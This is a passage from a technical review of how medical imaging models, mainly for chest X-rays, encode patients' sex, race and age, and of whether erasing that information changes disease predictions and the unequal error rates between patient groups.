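He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that an attribute can be guessed from the diagnosis if the two are associated. If a model's features predict the attribute with a higher AUC than the diagnosis alone does, that is evidence that they contain further information about it, but a lower AUC doesn't rule this out. In MIMIC-CXR, the 14 disease labels gave an AUC of 0.61 for predicting whether a patient was Black, so Yang and colleagues' AUC of 0.78 is unlikely to come from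 those labels alone.

Some methods have the opposite problem and find patterns that aren't there. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) compares 13 ways of detecting possible shortcuts in features. Three of them, including one based on principal components, reported a shortcut every time on data that contained none.

### Medical and general-purpose encoders

General-purpose models can encode nearly as much about sex and race as medical ones. On CheXpert, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports linear-probe AUCs for sex and race of 1.00 and 0.78 for RAD-DINO, 0.98 and 0.76 for DINOv2, and 0.89 and 0.68 for BiomedCLIP. RAD-DINO started from DINOv2, which suggests that training on chest X-rays added only about 0.02 to each AUC. Disease training had a similarly small effect on ImageNet features. BiomedCLIP, a medical model, encodes less than the general-purpose DINOv2.

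Glocker and colleagues' disease classifier reached 0.91 to 0.95 for sex and 0.78 to 0.80 for race on the same collection, so RAD-DINO is clearly ahead on sex but not on race. Its lead on sex may be slightly inflated, because its probes used features averaged across all of a patient's images and its pretraining data included CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.94 for sex and 0.83 for race, close to the disease classifier's results on that dataset.

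Frozen features from other types of scan can be very informative about sex and race. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (Zheng, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.998 for sex and 0.88 for race. For retinal photographs, *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.82 for sex, about the same as the 0.80 that Munk and colleagues got by training a network directly to predict sex.

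*Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) reports a rare result for ethnicity outside the US categories, using data from the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch health study. Its network was trained to recognise the same eye in different photographs, and a linear classifier on the network's features distinguished four ethnic categories with an AUC of 0.93. The researchers say the features have "limited discriminative power" for demographic and disease variables. That fits the result for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease (0.74), but hardly the 0.93 for ethnicity. A single AUC for four categories also doesn't show how well the classifier recognised each group.

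Brain MRI gives the widest range of results. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, predicted sex from five frozen encoders in two datasets, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people). The balanced accuracies were:

| Encoder | Pretraining | OASIS-2 | MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain MRI, guided by age and anatomical measurements | 0.68 | 0.69 |
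| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain MRI, self-supervised | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| DINO-ViT | Photographs, self-supervised | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| SAM-Med3D | Scans of many organs, trained to outline structures | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain MRI, self-supervised | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Neither training on medical data nor self-supervision explains this ranking, since the encoder trained on photographs beats two of the three brain encoders, and the two self-supervised brain encoders perform very differently. How the scans are prepared may matter more. The AnatCL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR pipelines align each brain to a standard template, which can remove differences in size, while SAM-Med3D's pipeline has no brain-specific preparation.

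The probe may also affect the ranking. Bajar and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature. It works well when a few features carry most of the information, but a linear probe may do better when the information is spread across hundreds of features. AnatCL's 0.68 could therefore depend as much on how the model stores information about sex as on how much it stores.

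Bajar and colleagues caution that their encoders differ in design, training data and objective, and none of the other studies compares pretraining methods on the same data for sex or race either. Pérez-García and colleagues came close by training a version of RAD-DINO on the same 197,000 MIMIC-CXR images as BioViL-T, but they used it to test report writing and left it out of their comparison for sex, age and BMI. Including it would still have given an imperfect comparison, because this version started from the weights of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million photographs, and has about three times as many parameters as BioViL-T.

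## Do disease predictions use the encoded information?

There is fairly good evidence that disease classifiers use age, but weaker evidence that they use race and sex. The attributes a model encodes most strongly are often not the ones its predictions depend on most.

Inspecting the features can't establish whether a disease model uses an attribute. Glocker and colleagues inspected them and found only weak associations between race and the disease scores, and automated searches for shortcuts give conflicting results. Of the 13 search methods in *ShortKit-ML*, between 6 and 8 flagged sex in CheXpert features, depending on the model. Excluding the three methods that also flag data containing no shortcut, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did.

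A better test is to change the encoded information about the attribute and measure how the disease predictions change. Researchers have done this during training, by making a network encode more or less of an attribute, and after training, by removing the attribute from the network's features.

### Varying the encoding during training

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained many versions of the same disease model that encode a patient attribute to different degrees. They then checked whether the versions that encode it more strongly are also less fair.

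Each network is a multitask model with separate prediction parts for the disease and the attribute. During training, the errors of each part produce a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change every weight. The researchers multiply the attribute's gradient by a chosen number s before it reaches the backbone:

change to backbone = −(learning rate) × (disease gradient + s × attribute gradient)

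If s is positive, the backbone learns features that make the attribute easier to predict. If s is 0, only the disease labels shape the backbone, as in an ordinary disease model. If s is negative, each training step pushes the backbone to make the attribute harder to predict, so its features lose information about the attribute. The researchers used 25 values of s between −0.1 and 0.1 and trained five networks for each. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each network encoded the attribute.

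For race, they trained networks on CheXpert to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The label is more common in Black patients (19.8%) than in White patients (11.5%), so race could help a network predict it. They counted a model as fair if it found the same share of ill patients in both groups and wrongly flagged the same share of healthy ones. Across 123 models, those that encoded more about race tended to be less fair, with a Spearman correlation of 0.469. This correlation compares rankings, and would be 1 if a model that encoded more about race was always less fair, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. Some models that encoded less about race were fairer than the ordinary model and detected cardiomegaly just as well.

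This is more direct evidence that a chest X-ray model uses race than any probe can give, because the researchers changed the encoding instead of only measuring it. The 0.469 figure describes how consistently fairness changes with encoding, not the size of the changes, which could be small. Brown and colleagues say their method detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength.

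The method may also affect more than the encoded information about race. In the training data, Black patients labelled with cardiomegaly were about 12 years younger on average than White patients with the same label, so a backbone that loses information about race will probably lose some information about age too. Either loss could affect fairness.

The experiments on age are more convincing, because the researchers also varied how useful age was. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), once with the original data and twice after dropping some patients to widen or close the age gap between ill and healthy patients:

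| Training data | Average age with / without effusion | Disease AUC | Change in performance per decade of age | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 / 48 | 0.88 | 12% | 0.22 |
| Wider age gap | 56 / 45 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.67 |
| No age gap | 50 / 50 | 0.88 | 2% | −0.12 (not significant) |

Networks that encode more information about age are less fair only when age helps predict effusion. Two networks can encode age equally well but use it very differently. Among networks from which a probe could predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training without an age gap, and by 47% after training with the wider gap.

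When the task was to detect any abnormality, however, networks trained on the original data were fairer if they encoded more information about age. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model may use age too little for this task. Similarly, in the earlier toy example, model Q uses sex to cancel an error that model P does not correct.

The researchers also found an unfair model that encodes age but may not be unfair because of that encoding. Patients with acne in their skin photographs were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, and the model missed more acne in older people. But changing the age encoding had no significant effect on fairness (correlation 0.18, p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use age as a shortcut, because the correlation is nearly as large as the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and because the age encoding hardly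 changed over much of the range of s.

A simulation suggests that shortcut testing works when a shortcut is strong. The researchers added a red or green square to images of handwritten digits and made its colour correlate with the label. The method flagged all 50 cases with a strong correlation and 3 of the 50 with little or none. However, it requires training over a hundred networks. The result applies to a way of training a model on a particular dataset, so a hospital can't use the test on a finished product.

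### Removing an attribute from finished features

Concept erasure works on a backbone that is already trained. In its simplest form, projection, researchers calculate the average features of women and of men and take the difference, d. This is the sex direction. They then remove from each patient's features x whatever lies along it:

x′ = x − (x·d / d·d) d

Here x·d means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Afterwards, women and men have the same average features, so any weighted sum of the features also has the same average in both groups.

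Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected error than one that gives everybody the same prediction. This holds for any error measure in a broad class that includes the usual ones. They also proved that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better.

Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. It first rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, a step called whitening. It then removes the direction associated with the attribute and reverses the rescaling.

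An example shows how LEACE differs from projection. Suppose women average 1 higher than men on each of two uncorrelated features, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. A patient is average on the first feature and 4 above average on the second. Measured from the overall average, projection subtracts 2 from each feature. LEACE subtracts only 0.4 from each, because the second feature varies so much that a high value is weak evidence of being a woman. Both methods give women and men equal averages, but LEACE keeps more of the other information.

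Neither method blocks nonlinear classifiers, because groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

To test whether disease detection depends on the attribute, researchers train a new disease classifier on the altered features. The effect of erasure is the new classifier's AUC minus the AUC before erasure, so an effect of −0.02 means the AUC fell by 0.02.

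### How much accuracy depends on sex and race

The broadest test of this kind is *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, by Kim and colleagues. They used 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images, six frozen models that had not been trained on that dataset, ten chest findings and 24 patient attributes, including 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For each attribute, they used linear regression to predict each of a model's image features from that attribute, then subtracted the prediction. For sex, this means subtracting women's average features from each woman's features, and men's average features from each man's. They then retrained the classifier for each finding.

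| Attribute | How well a probe predicts it | Average loss of disease AUC | Average association with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.94 | Below 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUC 0.83 | 0.0015 | 0.24 |
| Age | Explains 55.5% of the variation | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| Atrial fibrillation | AUC 0.78 | 0.015 | 0.35 |
| Heart failure | AUC 0.77 | 0.018 | 0.38 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the features, but removing it made almost no difference to the disease predictions. Removing heart failure, which the features encode less well, had the largest effect.

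Kim and colleagues found that the loss depends much more on how closely an attribute is associated with the finding. They measured association with odds ratios. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, for example, 27% of scans from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients showed effusion. The odds are 27/73 and 16/84, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. The last column of the table averages the natural logarithms of such ratios, ignoring their signs, so 0 means no association. Across all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, this measure explained 51% of the variation in the loss. The choice of model made no detectable difference.

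The odds ratio doesn't explain why removing age lowers AUC eight times as much as removing race, because the two have nearly the same average association. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the researchers split age at the median to calculate its odds ratios, which hides the difference between, say, 65 and 90. They also suggest that the association with race is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from other illnesses.

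Erasing an attribute may also lower the AUC only slightly even when the classifier uses that attribute. In the toy example, model Q adds 0.5 to every woman's score, but both models rank all patients with fluid above all patients without it, so both have a disease AUC of 1.0. A classifier retrained without the sex feature would also reach 1.0, so erasing sex doesn't lower the AUC even though model Q uses it.

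Race similarly adds little to a good image classifier's AUC, even if the classifier uses it fully. This may reconcile the results of Kim and colleagues with those of Brown and colleagues. The fairer cardiomegaly models lost no accuracy, which is consistent with this. The Kim and Brown studies also differ in that one trained whole networks and the other trained only linear classifiers on frozen features.

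The removal was also incomplete, because a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 afterward. Kim and colleagues therefore limit their claim to linear use of the information. As a check, they removed five of the attributes with a nonlinear method and got the same ranking, with sex and race last.

### Why a loss does not prove use

A large effect from erasing an attribute can also be misleading. He et al. proved that when an attribute and a disease are associated, making the attribute unpredictable across all patients necessarily changes the disease scores, even if the classifier responded only to the disease.

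Their medical example is pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. The data are 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax is present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A perfect classifier would score every image with pneumothorax 1 and every other image 0, regardless of tubes. Its average score would be 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Linear erasure requires these averages to be equal. To make them equal while keeping the same gap in scores between images with and without pneumothorax, the classifier must score images with a tube 0.77 lower than images without one, for the same diagnosis.

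Using LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from RAD-DINO's features lowered the AUC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs that doctors had treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. He and colleagues then removed the tube information separately among patients with and without pneumothorax, which doesn't require patients with and without tubes to have the same average features overall. The AUC fell by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 before.

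The original classifier probably used the tubes. Its pneumothorax scores predicted whether a tube was present with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.886 for the true diagnosis alone. But the drop of 0.176 greatly overstates how much the classifier relied on them.

### Separating a shortcut from shared biology

A disease classifier might depend on the age direction for two reasons. It might use age as a shortcut, scoring older-looking patients higher because older patients in the training data are ill more often. Or there might be shared biology, or overlap, where the disease changes the body in some of the same ways as ageing, so removing signs of age also removes signs of the disease. Glaucoma and ageing, for example, both change the optic disc.

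*Shortcut or Overlap?*, by Ritvij Sharma, tries to separate the two by making age and sex useless for predicting the diagnosis. A shortcut depends on that association, so its erasure cost should disappear. An overlap is in the images themselves, so its cost should remain. The test has four steps:

1. Erase the sex direction and the direction from under 60 to 60 and over, retrain the disease classifier, and measure the erasure cost for all patients.
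2. Pair each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Retrain the classifier on these pairs alone and measure the cost again.
3. Randomly reassign ages and sexes among the paired patients, rebuild the two directions from this shuffled data, and erase those instead. This measures what it costs to remove two directions that have nothing to do with age or sex.
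4. Subtract the average shuffled cost from the real one. The result is the excess cost. Repeat the procedure with 20 different random pairings.

For one model and disease, with patients matched by age alone, removing the real directions lowered prediction performance by 0.0096. Removing shuffled directions lowered it by 0.0016, so the excess drop was 0.0080. This control matters more in early layers. There, with matched patients, removing the real directions from the same model lowered performance by 0.023, but removing shuffled directions lowered it just as much, so the drop is not strong evidence of shared biology.

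Sharma used one frontal NIH X-ray per patient, with 1,496 cases of cardiomegaly, 3,033 of pleural effusion and 8,000 images without findings. The ill patients were about five years older on average. The models were RAD-DINO and two sizes of DINOv2:

| Disease | Model | Cost, all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | RAD-DINO | −0.016 | −0.0017 | +0.0005 |
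| Cardiomegaly | DINOv2, base | −0.026 | −0.0059 | 0.0000 |
| Cardiomegaly | DINOv2, large | −0.023 | −0.0080 | −0.0002 |
| Effusion | RAD-DINO | −0.013 | +0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| Effusion | DINOv2, base | −0.022 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |
| Effusion | DINOv2, large | −0.016 | 0.0000 | +0.0003 |

Across all patients, erasure lowered the AUC by 0.013 to 0.026. For effusion, matching pairs on age removed almost all of the loss. For cardiomegaly, a small loss remained until the pairs were also matched on sex. Sharma therefore concludes that the classifiers use age as a shortcut when predicting effusion, and both age and sex when predicting cardiomegaly. Matching only on age would have led to the sex shortcut for cardiomegaly being mistaken for shared biology.

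### How reliable the matched test is

Sharma checked the test on cases with known answers. Sharma imitated shared biology by shifting the features of patients with cardiomegaly towards those of older people by a quarter of a standard deviation. The excess change in AUC was then −0.010, far larger than any value from the real data after matching on age and sex. Sharma also imitated a pure age shortcut by creating artificial disease labels that depended partly on patients' ages. The excess change should then have been about 0, but in three of six attempts with one of two retinal models, it was as large as −0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 AUC as the test's resolution.

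The test can still miss shared biology. When the author built an artificial disease label directly from the age direction, the test didn't detect the connection, because the classifier could reconstruct the erased information from related features. The results make a large overlap along the age and sex directions unlikely, but the test could miss an overlap spread across many features.

The proof by He and colleagues also suggests that erasing age can lower the AUC even if the classifier never used age. If ill patients are older, the difference between the average features of older and younger patients includes some signs of the disease, so erasing that difference erases those signs too. Matching removes the association between age and disease, and with it this loss. A drop in AUC that disappears after matching could therefore be a side effect of erasure rather than a sign that the classifier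 used age as a shortcut.

The cataract results in Sharma's paper suggest that this can happen. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012, and the loss disappeared after matching on age, as it did for effusion. But classifiers still detected cataract with an AUC of about 0.96 among patients of the same age, compared with 0.97 among all patients. Sharma concludes that the classifiers didn't depend on age, although this pattern would count as a shortcut under the paper's own rule. The losses on chest X-rays are also small enough to be a side effect of erasure. He and colleagues found in tests on face photographs that linear classifiers lost 0.011 to 0.014 AUC on average in the way their proof predicts, and 0.031 to 0.039 when the association was strong.

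A separate check gives better evidence that the chest X-ray classifiers use age. Among patients with no findings, the classifiers gave older people higher disease scores, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.27. Different rates of recorded disease can't explain this, because none of these patients had a recorded disease, but early or unrecorded illness in older patients might explain part of it. The classifiers probably use age, while the evidence that they use sex depends more on the matched test.

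Here too, the amount of information in the features didn't predict how much AUC fell when age and sex were erased. RAD-DINO encoded age best, explaining about 85% of the variation in age compared with 68% to 73% for the DINOv2 models, but lost the least AUC for both diseases. One reason may be that RAD-DINO detects the diseases better, which leaves less for age and sex to add. In PAPILA, a small collection of retinal photographs, DINOv2 encoded age less well than the retinal model RETFound (34% compared with 65%) but lost more AUC for glaucoma (0.090 compared with 0.057).

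All of these results come from new linear classifiers that the author trained on features from frozen backbones, so they don't describe a disease model already in use at a hospital. They also don't cover ethnicity or race, because neither retinal collection records ethnicity and the chest X-ray tests covered only age and sex.

The matching also didn't control for the hospital site or the X-ray machine, and differences in how X-rays are taken can affect a classifier's results. *DDxBasis* (2026) tested another chest X-ray classifier built on frozen features, comparing ill and healthy patients whose view position either fitted the usual pattern for the disease or went against it. The AUC was 0.225 higher when the view position fitted the pattern. If older patients more often have their X-rays in bed, some of the apparent use of age could be the use of view position.

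### What happens after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a foundation model, which means continuing to train some of its weights on the disease they want to detect. Sharma tested this with RETFound and glaucoma by training the last 4 of its 24 blocks of layers, three times on each of two retinal collections:

| Collection | Model | Disease AUC | Correlation between glaucoma score and age in eyes without glaucoma | Fall in AUC when patients are matched on age |
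|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (420 eyes) | Frozen | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| PAPILA (420 eyes) | Fine-tuned | 0.83–0.84 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.10–0.11 |
| ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes) | Frozen | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes) | Fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On PAPILA, the overall AUC hardly changed, but the glaucoma score became much more closely related to age. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved detection, including among patients of the same age.

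PAPILA is much smaller, and its healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma. Either difference could explain why fine-tuning strengthened the shortcut only there. PAPILA had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well. No equivalent experiment exists for chest X-rays, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning would make those models rely more on age or sex.

### When using sex or age is justified

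Sharma calls the use of age a fairness problem because the model may wrongly flag a healthy older patient. But the matched test counts any use of the association between age and disease as a shortcut, even when the association is real and medically useful.

Suppose 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones have effusion, and the two groups are the same size. An X-ray shows a sign that is four times as common in patients with effusion as in those without. By Bayes' rule, the probability of effusion is then 31% for a younger patient and 50% for an older one. A model that ignores age would give both patients about 41%, which is too high for the younger patient and too low for the older one. Doctors also adjust their estimates in this way when they consider a patient's age.

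Sex or age can also affect what a disease looks like. Brown and colleagues mention hereditary hair loss, which usually follows a different pattern in women than in men. A model might need to take sex into account to recognise both patterns. Their other examples are diseases that are more common in some groups, such as breast cancer in women. A model that ignores such differences may be less accurate.

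Whether the use of an attribute is justified depends on where the model is used. In the example above, the adjustment is right only if effusion is twice as common in older patients at the hospital using the model. If the training data came from a hospital that mostly X-rayed older patients when they were very ill, the model would overestimate older patients' risk at other hospitals. Brown and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their effusion models. The models trained with the wider age gap had the highest AUC on test data with the same gap, but did worse on data without it.

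A model that uses correct group averages can still harm patients who differ from them. It may miss breast cancer in a man if it relies too much on sex, or melanoma in someone with dark skin if it relies on skin colour. A model can also give such an attribute more weight than the signs of disease in the image, which Brown and colleagues describe as a form of stereotyping. A radiologist may also count age twice by adjusting for it without realising that the model's score already does.

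The case for using race is weaker. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social construct and consider any use of it likely to be a shortcut. In their cardiomegaly data, Black patients at Stanford had the label more often, so a model that gave them higher scores would match that pattern. The higher rate could reflect differences in heart disease, in who gets an X-ray or in how radiologists describe what they see. A model that learns the average difference can't distinguish between these causes, and only a difference in heart disease would be a medical reason to score a patient higher.

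## Does encoding cause unequal errors, and does removing it help?

Chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some patient groups than in others. Encoded demographic information could be the cause, but so could differences in the patients' ages, their illnesses or how staff took the X-rays. The evidence that encoding contributes is fairly good for age and weaker for race and sex. Removing the information has narrowed gaps between age groups, but it is uncertain how removal affects gaps between racial groups.

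### Who gets missed

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on the MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH collections, separately and combined, using 707,626 images in total (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021). They focused on the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels "no finding". If a hospital used the model to decide whom to see first, these patients would go to the back of the queue. A patient given the wrong diagnosis would still see a doctor, who might notice the mistake.

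In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection for which they had data on race, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease in Hispanic women more often than in White women. Glocker and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same collection, with a different cut-off, and their figures give an idea of the size of the gaps. Their model wrongly gave "no finding" to 25% of Black patients' abnormal scans, compared with 19% for White patients and 17% for Asian patients. The figures were 21% for women and 19% for men.

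The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards calling these patients healthy and aren't simply less accurate for them. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what causes this bias.

The result also depends on the measure. When the researchers calculated how often a "no finding" label was wrong, the rate tended to be lower for women and younger patients than for men and older patients. Suppose 20 of 100 younger patients are ill and the model misses 30% of them, while 60 of 100 older patients are ill and it misses 15%. The model gives "no finding" to 80% of the healthy younger patients and 60% of the healthy older ones. An ill younger patient is then twice as likely to be missed as an ill older one. But the "no finding" label is wrong for only 6 of the 70 younger patients who receive it (9%), compared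 with 9 of 33 older patients (27%), because fewer of the younger patients are ill.

The NIH collection is an exception to the pattern, because the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80, although the figure for the over-80s comes from only 37 images. The hospital is also unusual, because it admits patients with the illnesses its researchers are studying. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Sahar Askari and Amin Golnari found the reverse for sex in the same collection, with underdiagnosis rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher in women. The gap between age groups is more consistent in the other collections and can be large. With a foundation model, Yang and colleagues found a difference of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

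All of these rates are accurate only if the labels taken from radiology reports are correct. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, the patients they miss are counted as healthy and the true gaps are larger.

### Differences between the patients

Glocker and colleagues suspected that much of the gap came from the test patients. They redrew their test sets, sampling scans with replacement so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. They didn't retrain the models or change what the features encode. The table shows the error rates before and after:

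| Error | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: abnormal scans labelled "no finding" | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR: abnormal scans labelled "no finding" | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| CheXpert: effusions missed | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| | Resampled | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| MIMIC-CXR: effusions missed | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
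| | Resampled | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The "no finding" gap disappears on CheXpert and shrinks from 6 percentage points to 1 between Black and White patients on MIMIC-CXR.

One reason may be that the groups have different illnesses. In the original MIMIC-CXR test set, about 38% of White patients' abnormal scans show pleural effusion, compared with 27% of Black patients'. Models seem less likely to miss effusion than some other findings, since Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusion was less common, and lung lesions more common, among the patients their model missed than among ill patients in general. Suppose a model misses 5% of scans with effusion and 28% of other abnormal scans, whatever the patient's race. Its underdiagnosis rate would still be 19% for White patients and 22% for Black patients.

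This affects the choice of remedy, because removing racial information from such a model wouldn't close the gap. But it makes less difference to patients, since a hospital can't resample the people who arrive, and a model used in Boston would still miss disease more often in Black patients.

The gap in missed effusions hardly changes after resampling. Glocker and colleagues conclude that their models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. This holds on CheXpert, where the resampled AUC is 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC is slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients (0.90 compared with 0.89), and the model gives them fewer false alarms (16% compared with 22%). That model distinguishes patients with effusion from those without it about equally well in both groups, but it gives Black patients lower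 effusion scores.

The researchers also tested each model on the collection it was not trained on. In MIMIC-CXR, the model trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled 25% of Black patients' abnormal scans and 19% of White patients' abnormal scans as "no finding". The model trained on MIMIC-CXR had the same error rates. They take this as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients and not from anything the models learned. However, Black patients have effusion less often and "no finding" more often in both collections, so a network could learn the same shortcut from either. The test would be more convincing with a training collection in which these differences were reversed.

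### One cut-off for everyone

As with the multitask model, racial groups can have similar AUCs but different error rates at a shared cut-off. In August 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues tested how general this pattern is. They used 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine frozen backbones and 13 findings. Each model had a single cut-off, chosen to detect 80% of positive scans in a validation set. For each model, they measured the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference is always above zero, even when a model is equally good for every group, so they also estimated how large it would be by chance.

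| Race differences within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in the share of disease detected | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 scans without the finding | 12 | 6 |
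| Median difference expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

A false alarm here is a scan on which the model reports a disease that isn't there. Underdiagnosis is the opposite error, but higher disease scores for one group would cause both more false alarms in that group and more missed disease in the others.

The researchers recommend that hospitals check the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. This is sensible, but the results don't show that the models rank patients equally well in every group. A difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR or 0.07 in CheXpert to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so the difference of 0.02 that Glocker and colleagues found for effusion on CheXpert would not have been significant.

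The study also doesn't explain why the scores differ. Either a model that adds a fixed amount to one racial group's scores, as model Q did for women in the toy example, or a difference in severity between the groups would produce this pattern. Age and view position don't fully explain it, because the differences in false alarms remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, view and age band.

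These comparisons included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. The only separate test of ethnicity used retinal images and found no significant differences, but it included only 104 Hispanic patients and could have missed large ones.

One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several problems with this. Two sexes, four racial groups and four age bands make 32 combinations, and small groups don't provide enough data to set a cut-off precisely. The hospital would also have to know each patient's race, which depends on how people identify themselves. Equalising both missed disease and false alarms can require deliberately making the model worse for one group. Lotter's separate cut-offs for each view position avoid most of these problems because they don't use race.

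### Comparing models that encode more and less

Resampling and cut-offs concern only the errors. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examines how the errors relate to encoding by comparing many models. The researchers trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels ("no finding", effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four attributes (age, sex, race, and race combined with sex), six training methods, 12 training configurations and three random starts.

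They measured encoding with a linear probe and fairness by the gap in missed disease between two groups: patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, women and men, Black and White patients, or Black women and White men. With ordinary training, the gap between the age groups reached 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps for it. These are the correlations that the researchers highlight:

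| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Race and sex combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

The reported p-values imply that each correlation comes from only about 25 to 35 models, but that is enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

A correlation across models can't establish that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts, although the researchers write that they "confirm" this. The models differ in their training settings, and one setting could affect both how strongly a model encodes demographics and how unequal its errors are. For example, some settings might make a network keep more detail from the image. A probe would then predict age better, and the extra detail could also change the disease scores of younger and older patients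 by different amounts, even if the model didn't use age itself.

Brown and colleagues provide better evidence because they deliberately changed the encoding in their shortcut testing, and their result for race and cardiomegaly agrees with the other study. Together, the two studies make it likely that encoding contributes to some of the gaps.

Kim and colleagues found that sex is the easiest attribute to predict from the features and one of the least important for diagnosis. This is consistent with these correlations because Kim and colleagues compared different attributes within the same models, whereas the correlations compare different models on the same attribute. A model that encodes age more strongly than another model does may also rely on it more, even if age generally matters more than sex.

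### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

The same researchers tested five alternatives to ordinary training:

- **ReSample** balances how often each group appears during training.
- **GroupDRO** gives more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst.
- **DANN** trains a second classifier to predict the group from the features, and trains the backbone to make it fail, much like a negative s in shortcut testing.
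- **CDANN** does the same separately for patients with and without the disease.
- **MA** averages the network's weights over the course of training and isn't aimed at fairness.

In tests on new patients from the same hospital, ordinary training left a 20-percentage-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in the rate of missed cardiomegaly. GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed this gap with a similar overall AUC.

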